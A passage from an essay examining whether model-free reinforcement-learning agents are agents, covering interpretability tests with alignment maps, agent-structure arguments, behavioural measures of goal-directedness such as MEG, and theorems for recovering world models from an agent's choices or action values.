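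In an invented example, one direction carries gender, with −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and another controls the verb, which is singular below 0 and plural above. Both subjects are singular, so both sentences have a value of −1 on the verb direction. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, (gender + number)/√2 and (number − gender)/√2. The experimenter replaces only the first coordinate of the "man" sentence with that of the "woman" sentence. In the old coordinates, gender is now 0 and number has risen from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". The difference in gender has moved the model along a direction unrelated to gender. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

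Its theorem gives the conditions under which an invertible linear map can do this. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, and another must steer the output. The groups must be tight and far enough apart for the gap between them to produce the needed shift along the second direction. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

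Parasites also appear in cases where researchers might mistake them for real mechanisms. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a published benchmark had proposed that such models might use a "carry the one" variable. Copying that variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find a part of the model that did this, but a slightly richer kind of map, which adds a free linear transformation of two coordinates, could. Within the plane it found, however, one diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other diagonal shifted the answer by ten. When the researchers deleted the plane, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so the model could evidently add without it. They note that this is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted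 parts. The same kind of map could also link the carry to shifts other than ten, which no correct method of addition would need.

### What disjointness adds

These results show that a test has to restrict its alignment maps, but not that it has to require disjoint parts. In the 2025 proof, each variable already has its own coordinate, so the construction satisfies both the disjointness requirement and the locality requirement with k = 1. Adding a disjointness requirement without restricting the maps therefore leaves the test as empty as before. A test could also restrict its maps to rotations without requiring a separate goal and world model. For instance, it could check whether a network encodes the single variable g · w from the two-button example. Other restrictions are possible, such as requiring a map to work on inputs it was not fitted to.

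Sutter and colleagues give a different reason for including disjoint sets in the definition of an abstraction. Without them, a map may be so entangled that it gives little insight into how the network works. This is a reason to prefer disjoint descriptions when they exist, but it leaves open what to conclude when they don't.

A defender can still argue that disjointness is needed for mixed swaps, in which an experimenter takes the goal from one input and the world model from another. The two must occupy different coordinates, because the experimenter can't overwrite one coordinate with two recordings. Mixed swaps are the most demanding part of the test, and they make it harder for a parasite to pass. If the corridor's wiring never varies, a map can fake a goal by linking whatever direction registers the goal sign to a direction that pushes towards "up". Once the wiring varies, the same change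 of goal has to produce "up" under normal wiring and "down" under crossed wiring, which a fixed push towards one button can't do.

So disjointness lets the experimenter test a more specific hypothesis. Whether a network that fails the test could still be an agent depends on why an agent would need separate parts.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Bubblesort and quicksort produce the same sorted lists by different methods. *Behavior versus structure*, a short introduction to research on agent structure, argues that this kind of difference matters for safety in AI systems. A system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas agent-like structure is supposed to imply agent-like behaviour in general.

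The second half of that is too strong, since a planner with a bad model of a new situation will plan badly. But separate parts do have an advantage when goals and circumstances come in new combinations. A system that can represent ten goals and ten layouts separately, and can plan, can plan for a hundred combinations after learning twenty things. A system that stores one table of action values for each combination needs a hundred tables, and has no values to use for a new combination. If being an agent means pursuing a goal across changing circumstances, this looks like a difference in kind, and psychologists make a similar distinction when they define goal-directed action.

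Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of agency, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. If it does, the dispute over value-based agents matters much less, because any network that behaved enough like an agent would have that architecture.

John Wentworth's version, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, starts from a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes. Wentworth hopes to prove that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process. The search process takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan, but it need not try every action in turn. This exchange is its only contact with the rest of the system. Such a boundary is called a Markov blanket, which means that, given what crosses it, the inside and the outside carry no further information about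 each other. The world model needs its own boundary, through which it takes in observations and answers queries. A proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts would not be enough.

This is close to the disjointness requirement, and a comment on the post describes an agent that would not meet it. The agent starts with some plan and repeatedly samples several possible world models. Each time, it scores the models by how well they fit the evidence and adjusts the plan towards what would work in each, giving more weight to those that fit better. It never stores a best guess about the world or a probability for each possibility. The commenter argues that it should still arrive, over time, at the same plan as an agent that first worked out what to believe and then planned. If that's right, an agent can be competent without having separate parts.

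However, the entangled agent generally needs more computation, so an agent that must be both competent and efficient might still need separate parts. Another example in the same discussion supports this. A computer builds robots every day and copies whichever did best the day before. It improves slowly, and it is hard to say where its world model is. To speed it up, engineers could train a predictor of how each robot design would perform and search for designs that the predictor rates highly. The system would then have a clear world model and a clear planner. Here efficiency favors separation, whereas Millidge argues that merging saves computation. The two points are compatible because merging reduces the computation needed for each decision once an agent has learned its task, while a separate model reduces the work of finding out what to do in the first place.

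### Keeping lookup tables out

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair tries to make agent structure a matter of degree. Altair proposes running every policy in every environment of some class, up to a time T, scoring its overall performance, and discarding the policies that score too low. Altair hopes to find a function that takes a policy's size, running time and performance and returns the minimum amount of agent structure the policy must have. The environments have to be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy that simply followed the left wall would always get out. Altair specifies what kind of mathematical object each ingredient is but leaves most of the definitions open, so this is not yet even a conjecture.

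Lookup tables are the obvious objection to this argument. For any policy that does well, there could be a table that lists the same action for every history of observations, and Altair regards such a table as having no agent structure. One remedy is to limit the length of a policy's description. With ten possible observations per step, the sixth step alone needs a million rows, so the limit soon excludes the table and leaves shorter programs that compute the same actions. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even with clever encoding, the table still grows with the number of entries. The other remedy is to require the policy to do well in more environments, since for any finite table there may be a larger class of environments for which it has no rows.

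A table of action values is harder to rule out than this suggests. It has one row for each state, not one for each history, so it can be short, often far shorter than a full table of transition probabilities. A limit on length might then exclude the planner first, unless the planner had a compact description of the dynamics. Wentworth's conditions avoid this case by ruling out environments that have no hidden state or too few states, and in a large enough world no table of action values would fit within the limit. In a small world, the argument has to rely on the robustness requirement, which the table fails because its values go out of date when the door locks, however few of them there are.

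### Inspecting and changing one part

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, starts from agents that engineers have built from separate parts. In *My AGI Threat Model*, the planner uses a world model to predict what would happen and a value function to judge it, and engineers know which part is which. In a model-free agent, planning may or may not emerge during training, and if it does, nobody has labeled where it is or what it aims at.

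*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* describes a single intervention that engineers could try only with an agent of the first kind. They would find the activity in the world model that stands for "human flourishing" and make the value function treat it as good. Byrnes expects the agent to reject a plan to fool itself into seeing flourishing everywhere, because it would judge the plan by its present values, just as someone who loves the moon would not settle for a paper circle on the ceiling.

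Engineers can't edit the goal separately in a table of action values. To make the table serve a new goal, they have to recompute its values row by row. This requires the transition function, which the table doesn't give them in a usable form. They also can't easily check the agent's current goal, because several zeros in a row of the table might mean that a prize is worthless to the agent or that a locked door keeps the agent from reaching it.

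Byrnes asks how engineers following this plan could tell that they had found the concept of flourishing and not, say, the concept of a person saying the words. A commenter goes further and argues that someone who can't tell a real smile from a forced one can only value the upward curve of the lips. Byrnes replies that people can care about things they will never see. Even so, a value attached to a concept inherits that concept's mistakes, so storing values and beliefs separately doesn't make them independent.

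Another difficulty is that the learned value function, which Byrnes separates from the world model, already depends on how the world works. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor has a world model and a stored value for each cell, with 0.9 for cell 3 and 0.81 for cell 2. Engineers add the locked door to the world model but leave the values unchanged. Looking one step ahead from cell 3, the agent calculates that pushing at the door, which leaves it in cell 3, is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while turning back is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. It therefore keeps pushing at the door. To benefit from the correction immediately, it would need to store the reward separately and recompute its values from that reward.

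The practical argument therefore supports separating reward from dynamics, which a world model and a value function do not do by themselves. It is also mainly about how to build agents, because a system without separate parts can be harder to repair and still be an agent.

### The verdict on a plain table

The requirement is most convincing for a table that has stopped learning. A reply in the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* distinguishes tables from programs that compute their answers by the fact that one can point to a row in a table and say that it holds this input and this output. Similarly, an agent that uses a table of action values reads only the row for cell 1 when it is in cell 1. If someone locks the door, that row still gives 0.729 for moving right, and the table has no single entry about the door that anyone could correct. In a planner that stores its reward separately,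 one correction to the world model changes what the agent does in every cell where the door matters.

One could reasonably say that such a table is not an agent, which fits the suspicion that the two-button agents merely have a habit of pressing a. The table together with its learning rule is a better candidate for an agent, since it would eventually adjust to the door, but only by trying the door many times.

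This conclusion may not hold for networks trained on action values. A network often has to produce values for states that weren't in its training data, so it can't look them up. It has to use regularities in the environment, and may learn something about what leads to what. Altair's argument about length gives some reason to expect structure in a policy that compresses a huge table into a short program, but doesn't yet show that the program is likely to represent the goal and the layout of the corridor in separate parts.

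## The argument that agency is a matter of behaviour

The first two arguments differ on what an agent must contain. On a third view, a system is an agent if it acts as something with a particular goal and particular knowledge would act, however it stores the two. A network that acts this way is an agent even if no alignment map can separate its goal from its knowledge.

### Dennett's three stances

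In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. The physical stance is to work out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is hopeless in practice. The design stance is to follow the instructions in the program. The intentional stance is to assume that the computer has certain goals and information, and work out the most reasonable move given both. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for the first two stances, so an opponent had to use the third. If such predictions work, the computer is an intentional system. Dennett claimed only that people can predict such a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it "really" has them.

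By this standard, a deep Q-network that plays an Atari game well is an easy case. Nobody can trace its weights by hand, but someone who knows how the game awards points can often guess what it will do. The five-cell corridor agent is a harder case, because its table is so short that an observer can look up the next move. Dennett recommends the intentional stance when a system's design is roughly optimal for its goals and the other two stances are impractical, but here the design stance is practical. So whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on the observer. Dennett accepts this, since he holds that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain and predict it.

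Dennett also holds that observers have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, since an action is evidence of what an agent wants only given what it believes, and vice versa. For animals, observers can use the needs of survival and the assumption that evolution designed them well to help work out both. For a trained network, they could similarly use the training reward, though only as a first guess, because the network may have acquired a different goal. If behaviour never reveals beliefs and desires separately, even in people, it is less alarming that the two-button tables don't either.

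### Scoring a policy against a goal

Dennett gave no way to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, supply one, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a policy π and a utility function U that it might be pursuing. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a family of predictions about how something pursuing U would act, at every level of competence. The score is the advantage of the best of these predictions over a uniform guess:

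MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π′(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here the maximum is over policies π′ in the family, the sum is over decisions d, o is what the agent observes, and n is the number of options. The expectation is over what happens when π acts, and the logarithms are natural.

In their example, a mouse in the middle of a small grid can tell whether there is cheese to its left or right, and steps towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also assigns 80% to stepping towards the cheese, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess gets log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it scores the same, because MEG counts predictability in either direction.

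In the five-cell corridor, the same table can get the maximum score or zero, depending on whether a door is locked and which goal the observer considers. Suppose the agent starts in cell 1, has four moves, and gets a utility of 1 for finishing in cell 5. Its table sends it right every time, which is the only way to get there, so it scores 4 × 0.69, or about 2.77. If someone then locks the door between cells 3 and 4 and leaves the table alone, the agent still presses "right" four times. But no policy can reach cell 5 any more, so the family contains only the uniform policy and the score is 0. If the observer instead tries a utility function that rewards being further to the right at every step, the score is 2.77 again, even with the door locked.

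Value-based agents suit this measure well. In a Markov decision process, each π′ gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q is a softened version of the action value for U and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. An agent that always takes the highest-value action is the limit as β goes to infinity. Q merges reward and dynamics, but the measure still applies because the observer supplies the utility function and has access to the environment.

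However, the observer's choice of utility function must be restricted. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every policy maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever action the policy takes after a given history and 0 to every other action. A robot that only twitches then maximises the utility of twitching. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing utility functions over variables such as the agent's position, and excluding its actions. Unrestricted alignment maps have a similar problem, because they can fit any algorithm to almost any network, so a restriction is needed whether one looks at behaviour or internals.

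### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

They illustrate this with a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse goes where it intends with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right, and 0.3 if it heads left. If an experimenter lowers p to 0.25 and the mouse has time to learn about the change, it should switch to heading left. It should also switch if the ice stays the same but q falls to 0.1.

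The difference between the two probabilities is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), a product like g · w in the two-button example, so a switch from right to left doesn't reveal which factor changed. The experimenter can learn more by also making cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such interventions into an algorithm that identifies, without looking inside the agent, which variables are decisions and which the agent values for their own sake. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally.

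For a Q-learner, the result depends on what counts as part of the system. Suppose the mouse runs on a table with the entries 0.7 for right and 0.3 for left. If learning has stopped, lowering p to 0.3 doesn't change the table, so the mouse keeps heading right and fails the test. If it keeps learning and exploring, the entries move towards 0.3 for right and 0.7 for left, and it starts heading left. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy is in general not an agent, but that the policy together with its training process is. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adjust, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known.

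The defender of separate parts reached the same verdict about the plain table, for a different reason. The verdict is also uncomfortably broad, because if designers count as part of the system, a hammer seems to qualify as an agent too, since people would have shaped it differently if nails worked differently. It may be that the larger system is the agent and the hammer isn't, but then an engineer who wants to know about a network with frozen weights has learned only that its training was goal-directed.

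The boundaries between agents can also fall inside the learner. When Kenton and colleagues apply their algorithm to a one-step actor-critic system, they find two agents. The critic adjusts its values to match the reward, and the actor picks whatever action the critic rates highest. Only the critic responds directly to a change in how actions affect the world. If the model leaves out the variables that separate the two, it shows a single agent pursuing reward. MacDermott and colleagues object to another choice the method requires. The modeller must label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", and the same situation contains an agent only when these labels are used.

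Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, reach a similar conclusion about intentions. They use a legal definition on which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward can stand in for the want. The belief is harder to account for, because a model-free agent cannot predict what its action will lead to, though training did make it more likely to choose actions that led to the outcome. They also consider a failure test, on which an agent intends the effects without which it would regard its action as a failure, and suggest that agents with value functions might meet a version based on disappointment. In a Q-learner, the obvious sign of disappointment would be a negative temporal-difference error. Ashton and Franklin suggest that one can call model-free agents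 intentional only in conjunction with their training environment, and that explaining what such an agent intends still takes a model of the world, which someone else has to provide.

### A matter of degree

Some people would require an agent to have a model. Adam Shimi considered this in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* after finding a textbook passage that compares model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour in animals and model-free learning to habit. According to the textbook, goal-directed behaviour is controlled by knowledge of the value of goals and the consequences of actions, whereas habits are triggered more or less automatically by stimuli.

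Shah replied that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, but that strong model-free game players are too. The two kinds of agent usually reach similar performance, and the model-free kind often ends up better after more practice. Shimi then asked about a model-based agent that never updates its model when the environment changes. Shah, who sees goal-directedness as a continuous spectrum, agreed that such an agent would be less goal-directed. Shah also gave the example of an agent that gets through simple mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall, which seems somewhat goal-directed even though it is hard to find a model in it. Shimi answered that an agent that *learned* this rule would presumably have inferred it from a model of mazes, but Shah had meant an agent whose programmers wrote the rule in.

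This seems right about the examples, but it makes the position harder to use in a test. The mouse's score of 0.19 is a matter of degree in that the mouse could be more reliable. The wall-follower is perfectly reliable in simple mazes but fails in others, so its range is limited. An agent can be high on reliability and low on range, or the reverse, and MEG measures only reliability.

### Two players who make the same moves

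Shah's earlier work includes a case that challenges the behavioural view. One program plays noughts and crosses by minimax search, working through possible continuations and assuming the opponent replies as well as possible. Another looks up its moves in a table, and the two make the same move in every position. The table need not be large. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) gives one with 22 entries that never loses.

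MEG gives both players the same score for any goal, because it depends only on the policy. Shah's intuition, however, was that the search program is more goal-driven. Someone who shares this intuition must justify it by either examining the players' internal workings or finding a difference in their behaviour.

The players do behave differently if behaviour includes what they would do under other rules. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost, the search program would play differently as soon as someone entered the new rule. The table has nowhere to enter a rule, so someone would have to work out new moves and write them in. Shah characterised goal-directed agents as those whose behaviour in new circumstances can be predicted by asking what would best achieve the goal, and only the search program meets that standard.

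A critic can then enlarge the table to cover both sets of rules, with a switch between them, so that the players match under both. The behavioural view has to treat them alike over that range, and can tell them apart only with a third set of rules. For any finite range there is a table that passes, so a defender who wants to exclude all tables has to appeal to something internal, such as the limits on length in the debate over agent structure. Otherwise, they can accept that a big enough table is an agent over the range it covers. It would be an odd agent, mostly because it is hard to see how anyone could have filled in the table without doing the planning first.

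### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither behaviour nor internals can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Several of their cases are variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so behaviour can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour is again optimal. They conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, since under it every agent is goal-directed towards whatever it cannot affect.

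That conclusion misreads the measure. MEG gives a score of 0 in these cases, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge for the grid without cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret a score as the amount of evidence for a goal. A mouse in an empty grid provides no such evidence, just as the corridor agent provides no evidence that it wants the prize once the door is locked. Putting the mouse in a grid with cheese would address the problem. The cases do show that one environment may not be enough to reveal an agent's goal.

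Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and one can always describe the goal in more detail. An experimenter can test some of these descriptions, for instance by offering a second cheese, but not all of them. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues has the same problem. In a windy grid with a cliff, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of trying. When they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score with four squares was 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted it better than the reward that had produced it.

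Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. If the mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A defender can hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment. This makes the problem manageable, but the result holds only for that opponent.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to looking inside an agent support the behavioural view on balance. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that detects the goal in one may miss it in another. A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese while registering only something yellow. To show the difficulty in practice, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained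 probes to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the disjointness requirement, though, because an interchange intervention compares one network's activity on different inputs and doesn't require finding a common pattern in the weights of many networks. Sorting points into two classes is also a minimal example of having a goal.

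MacDermott and colleagues see a possible advantage in examining a network's internals as well as its behaviour. MEG can give two almost identical policies very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. Knowing the algorithm a network has learned might reveal which variables it is trying to control, including in new situations. The researchers propose applying MEG to utility functions over a network's hidden states. The study of position and goal in a language-model agent likewise combined behavioural tests with probing.

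The charge of subjectivity still holds in one respect, because a score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it. Dennett made much the same point in 1971. Two observers who agree on the environment, the decisions and the permitted utility functions should compute the same score for the same policy. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The disjointness requirement similarly requires agreement on which alignment maps to permit.

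## The argument that competent agents contain a recoverable world model

Theorems from 2025 and 2026 show that if an agent is competent at enough goals, someone who can watch its choices or read its action values can work out the transition function from them. Such an agent has a world model in the sense that this information is recoverable. These results make it harder to maintain that a model-free agent may know very little about what its actions do, which all three arguments so far allow.

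### Bets that reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues consider a finite environment in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward, and chooses actions based on the goal and what has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals to complete in order, or a set of such sequences, of which the agent needs to complete only one. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence.

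An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal of at most that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This is an assumption about performance only. The agent doesn't need consistent preferences, and it could work in any way at all. The theorem says that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

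|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and an experimenter wants to find this number without touching the lever. The agent's goal is to win either of two bets on ten pulls, and its first action serves only to choose the bet. If it starts with action a, it wins if the hatch opens at most k times. If it starts with action b, it wins if the hatch opens more than k times.

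With k = 2, the first bet wins with probability 0.38 and the second with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent begins with b. With k = 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, and it begins with a. The switch comes at k = 3 out of 10 pulls, which gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 must switch at either k = 2 or k = 3, so the estimate would be 0.2 or 0.3. More pulls give a finer estimate, but each pull adds two links to the chain, so ten pulls make a goal of depth 21.

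If the agent's failure rate never exceeds some fixed value below 1, the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. So even an agent that often fails at very long goals must have accurate information about the world. It can still be quite wrong about rare events, because the error may be large compared with a very small P. The proof also requires competence only at the bets, which is much less than competence at every goal of a given depth.

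The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often summarised as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that a good controller has a deterministic policy, and a policy that takes the same action in every state would qualify. Their own theorem improves on this because an experimenter can use the model it recovers to simulate the environment.

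Their experiment is less informative about model-free agents, because the agents they tested were model-based: each learned an explicit model and planned with it. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With long goals, a simplified version of the betting method recovered the transition probabilities with a mean error of about 0.16 from the least experienced agents and 0.03 from the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from the choices of an agent that certainly has one.

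### Why one-step goals force no model

The theorem does not hold for goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy places no bounds on any transition probability. To reach a given set of states in one step, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to get there. Their proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so every policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are.

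That proof relies on ties, but the problem also arises without them. If an agent presses a when asked for outcome X, we can infer at most that a is more likely than b to produce X. The agent would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01. Longer goals avoid this problem by making the agent weigh a transition against repetitions of the same transition, so its choices reveal how likely that transition is.

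The two-button agents choose only once, so the argument does not apply to them. Suppose one of them took its goal as an input, and pressed a for X and b for Y. An experimenter who already knew that the buttons never fail could infer which button produces which outcome. Without that knowledge, the experimenter could not tell whether the buttons work every time or only slightly more often than chance.

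### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For random policies, the failure rate δ must be below one half. An agent that picks between the two bets by tossing a fair coin wins half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance, so it meets the requirement for δ = 1/2 even though its choices carry no information about the world. Below that limit, the agent must favour the better bet whenever that bet's chance of winning exceeds one half by more than δ/(2(1 − δ)). In the lever example with δ = 0.2, this margin is 0.125, so the agent must favour "more than k" at k = 1 and "at most k" at k = 3, and can favour either bet only at k = 2. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, but with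 larger constants.

The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if all states look alike to the agent. Since the goals have no deadline, such an agent can act at random until it happens to have pulled the lever ten times, and the hatch opens as often as it would for any other agent. The only decision that matters is which bet to take at the start, which requires knowing the probability. Cifuentes points out that the agent could achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it had, because the goals refer to states it can't see. If goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden world. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false. So the agent has this knowledge largely because the goals require it, and a robot that follows instructions about things it can see may have much less.

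Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. "At most 3 times in 10" is a single goal with 176 alternatives, one for each permitted sequence of openings and failures. A simpler goal has only two, such as "the hatch opens once" and "the hatch stays shut s times in a row". If the hatch opens with probability 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (0.343) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures (0.240). Those two choices show that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For deterministic agents, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem, and the agent has to be good at far fewer goals.

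All these results require an agent that accepts goals as inputs. The corridor agents have one goal each, so the results don't apply to them. However, their action values contain more information than their choices, since a choice shows only which of two values is larger.

### Solving the Bellman equation for the world

Q-learning takes the world as given and looks for values that satisfy the Bellman equation. Letcher and colleagues take the values as given and look for a world. For a goal g, let

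M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g),

which is what arriving in s′ is worth, counting both the immediate reward and everything after it. V comes from the agent's own action values and policy, so an experimenter who knows the reward function can calculate every entry of M. The Bellman equation then becomes

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g), where the sum is over next states s′.

For each state and action, this gives one linear equation per goal, with the transition probabilities as unknowns. The whole system is MP = Q, where M has a row for each goal and a column for each state.

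The first corridor, with a reward of 1 in the bottom cell and γ = 0.9, shows how much this can reveal. Arriving in each cell is worth:

| Top | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The action value of moving down from cell 2 is 0.9. If every action has a single certain outcome, this move must lead to cell 3, because arriving in any other cell has a different value. Moving up from cell 2 has a value of 0.729, so it leads to cell 1. The experimenter can work out the other four moves in the same way, and so recover the whole layout from six numbers that an agent learned for one goal.

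Larger problems need an approximate method, which Letcher and colleagues call P-learning. It starts with a guess at P, calculates the values that this guess implies, and adjusts the guess to reduce the squared difference from the agent's actual values. For a table, each adjustment is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q),

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. With a small enough step size α, this converges to

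M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀.

Here P₀ is the initial guess, I is the identity matrix and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which equals the ordinary inverse when M has one. The values determine the first term. The second term is the part of the initial guess that the values do not determine, and it is zero if the columns of M are linearly independent.

For the agent in the top left of the two-button table, arriving in X is worth 1, arriving in Y is worth 0, and the value of button a is 1. P-learning starts with a guess of 0.5 for the probability of each outcome. It raises the probability of X to 1 but leaves that of Y at 0.5, because Y is worth 0 and its probability doesn't affect the value of a. The two estimates add up to 1.5, so they aren't valid probabilities. A variant that forces them to be non-negative and add up to 1 gives the right answer, 1 and 0.

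When a neural network represents P, the same idea can be applied using gradient descent. P-learning draws its sample transitions from the candidate model, so it needs no further interaction with the environment. Its target also stays fixed, unlike Q-learning's.

### How many goals it takes

In a finite deterministic world, one goal is almost always enough to recover the world model. The matching in the corridor worked because each cell had a different value, and Letcher and colleagues prove that states have different values under all reward functions except a set of measure zero. The maze with a single prize is one of the exceptions, but adding a little random noise to each state's reward during training breaks the ties between positions equally distant from the prize with probability 1.

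The values don't have to be exact either. If m is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest gap between the values of any two states, the proof guarantees perfect recovery as long as every action value is off by less than Δ / (2(1 + γm)). In the corridor, the smallest gap is 0.081, so recovery is still perfect with errors of up to about 0.014.

Recovering a world model is harder when moves can have random outcomes. Moving down from cell 2 might always lead to cell 3, or it might jump to the bottom with probability 0.9 and to the top with probability 0.1. Both possibilities have a value of 0.9, so they are value equivalent even though no two cells in this world are worth the same. Adding a second goal, with the reward at the top, rules out this jump, because it would then be worth 0.1 while the agent's table has 0.729. Other ambiguities remain. For example, under both goals, a move that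 always leads to cell 2 has the same value as one that leads to cell 1 or cell 3 with a probability of about 49% each, and to either end with a probability of about 0.7% each.

In general, a finite world with random transitions needs as many goals as states. With that many, the columns of M are linearly independent for almost all reward functions, and P is unique. If there is one goal for reaching each state, recovery can still fail, but only at special settings. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state world in which it fails when γ is exactly 1/√2 and succeeds at every other discount. Fewer goals suffice if each action can lead to only a few states. If an action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 generic goals are enough when the experimenter knows which states they are, and 2N − 1 when they don't. The conditions for continuous worlds are different and often require goals that cover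 the whole space.

Action values for a single goal can fail to identify the world model, even if the experimenter has them for all policies and all discount factors. Suppose a corridor leads to three rooms that the agent can never leave, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. One action might always lead to the room with reward 1, or it might lead to each of the other two half the time. The expected reward is 1 per step either way, whatever the discount factor and policy, so the action values, which are averages, don't distinguish the two cases. A second goal that rewards only the room that had reward 1 would distinguish them. A similar example can be constructed for any single reward function in a world with four or more states.

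A unique model is easier to get than these conditions suggest. Letcher and colleagues also show that, with at least as many goals as states, almost any table of numbers has exactly one best-fitting P, whether or not the numbers are correct. That includes a table filled in at random, although the "probabilities" in its P might be negative. A random table has no beliefs, so the existence of a unique model can't show that an agent has learned anything, even though they informally describe the extracted model as the agent's beliefs. Evidence of learning has to come from the model's accuracy.

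### Extracting models from trained agents

The agents in the experiments had far fewer goals than the theory requires in continuous worlds. The simplest environment, FourRooms, is a small grid world with four connected rooms. Letcher and colleagues recovered its transition function almost perfectly from agents with one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

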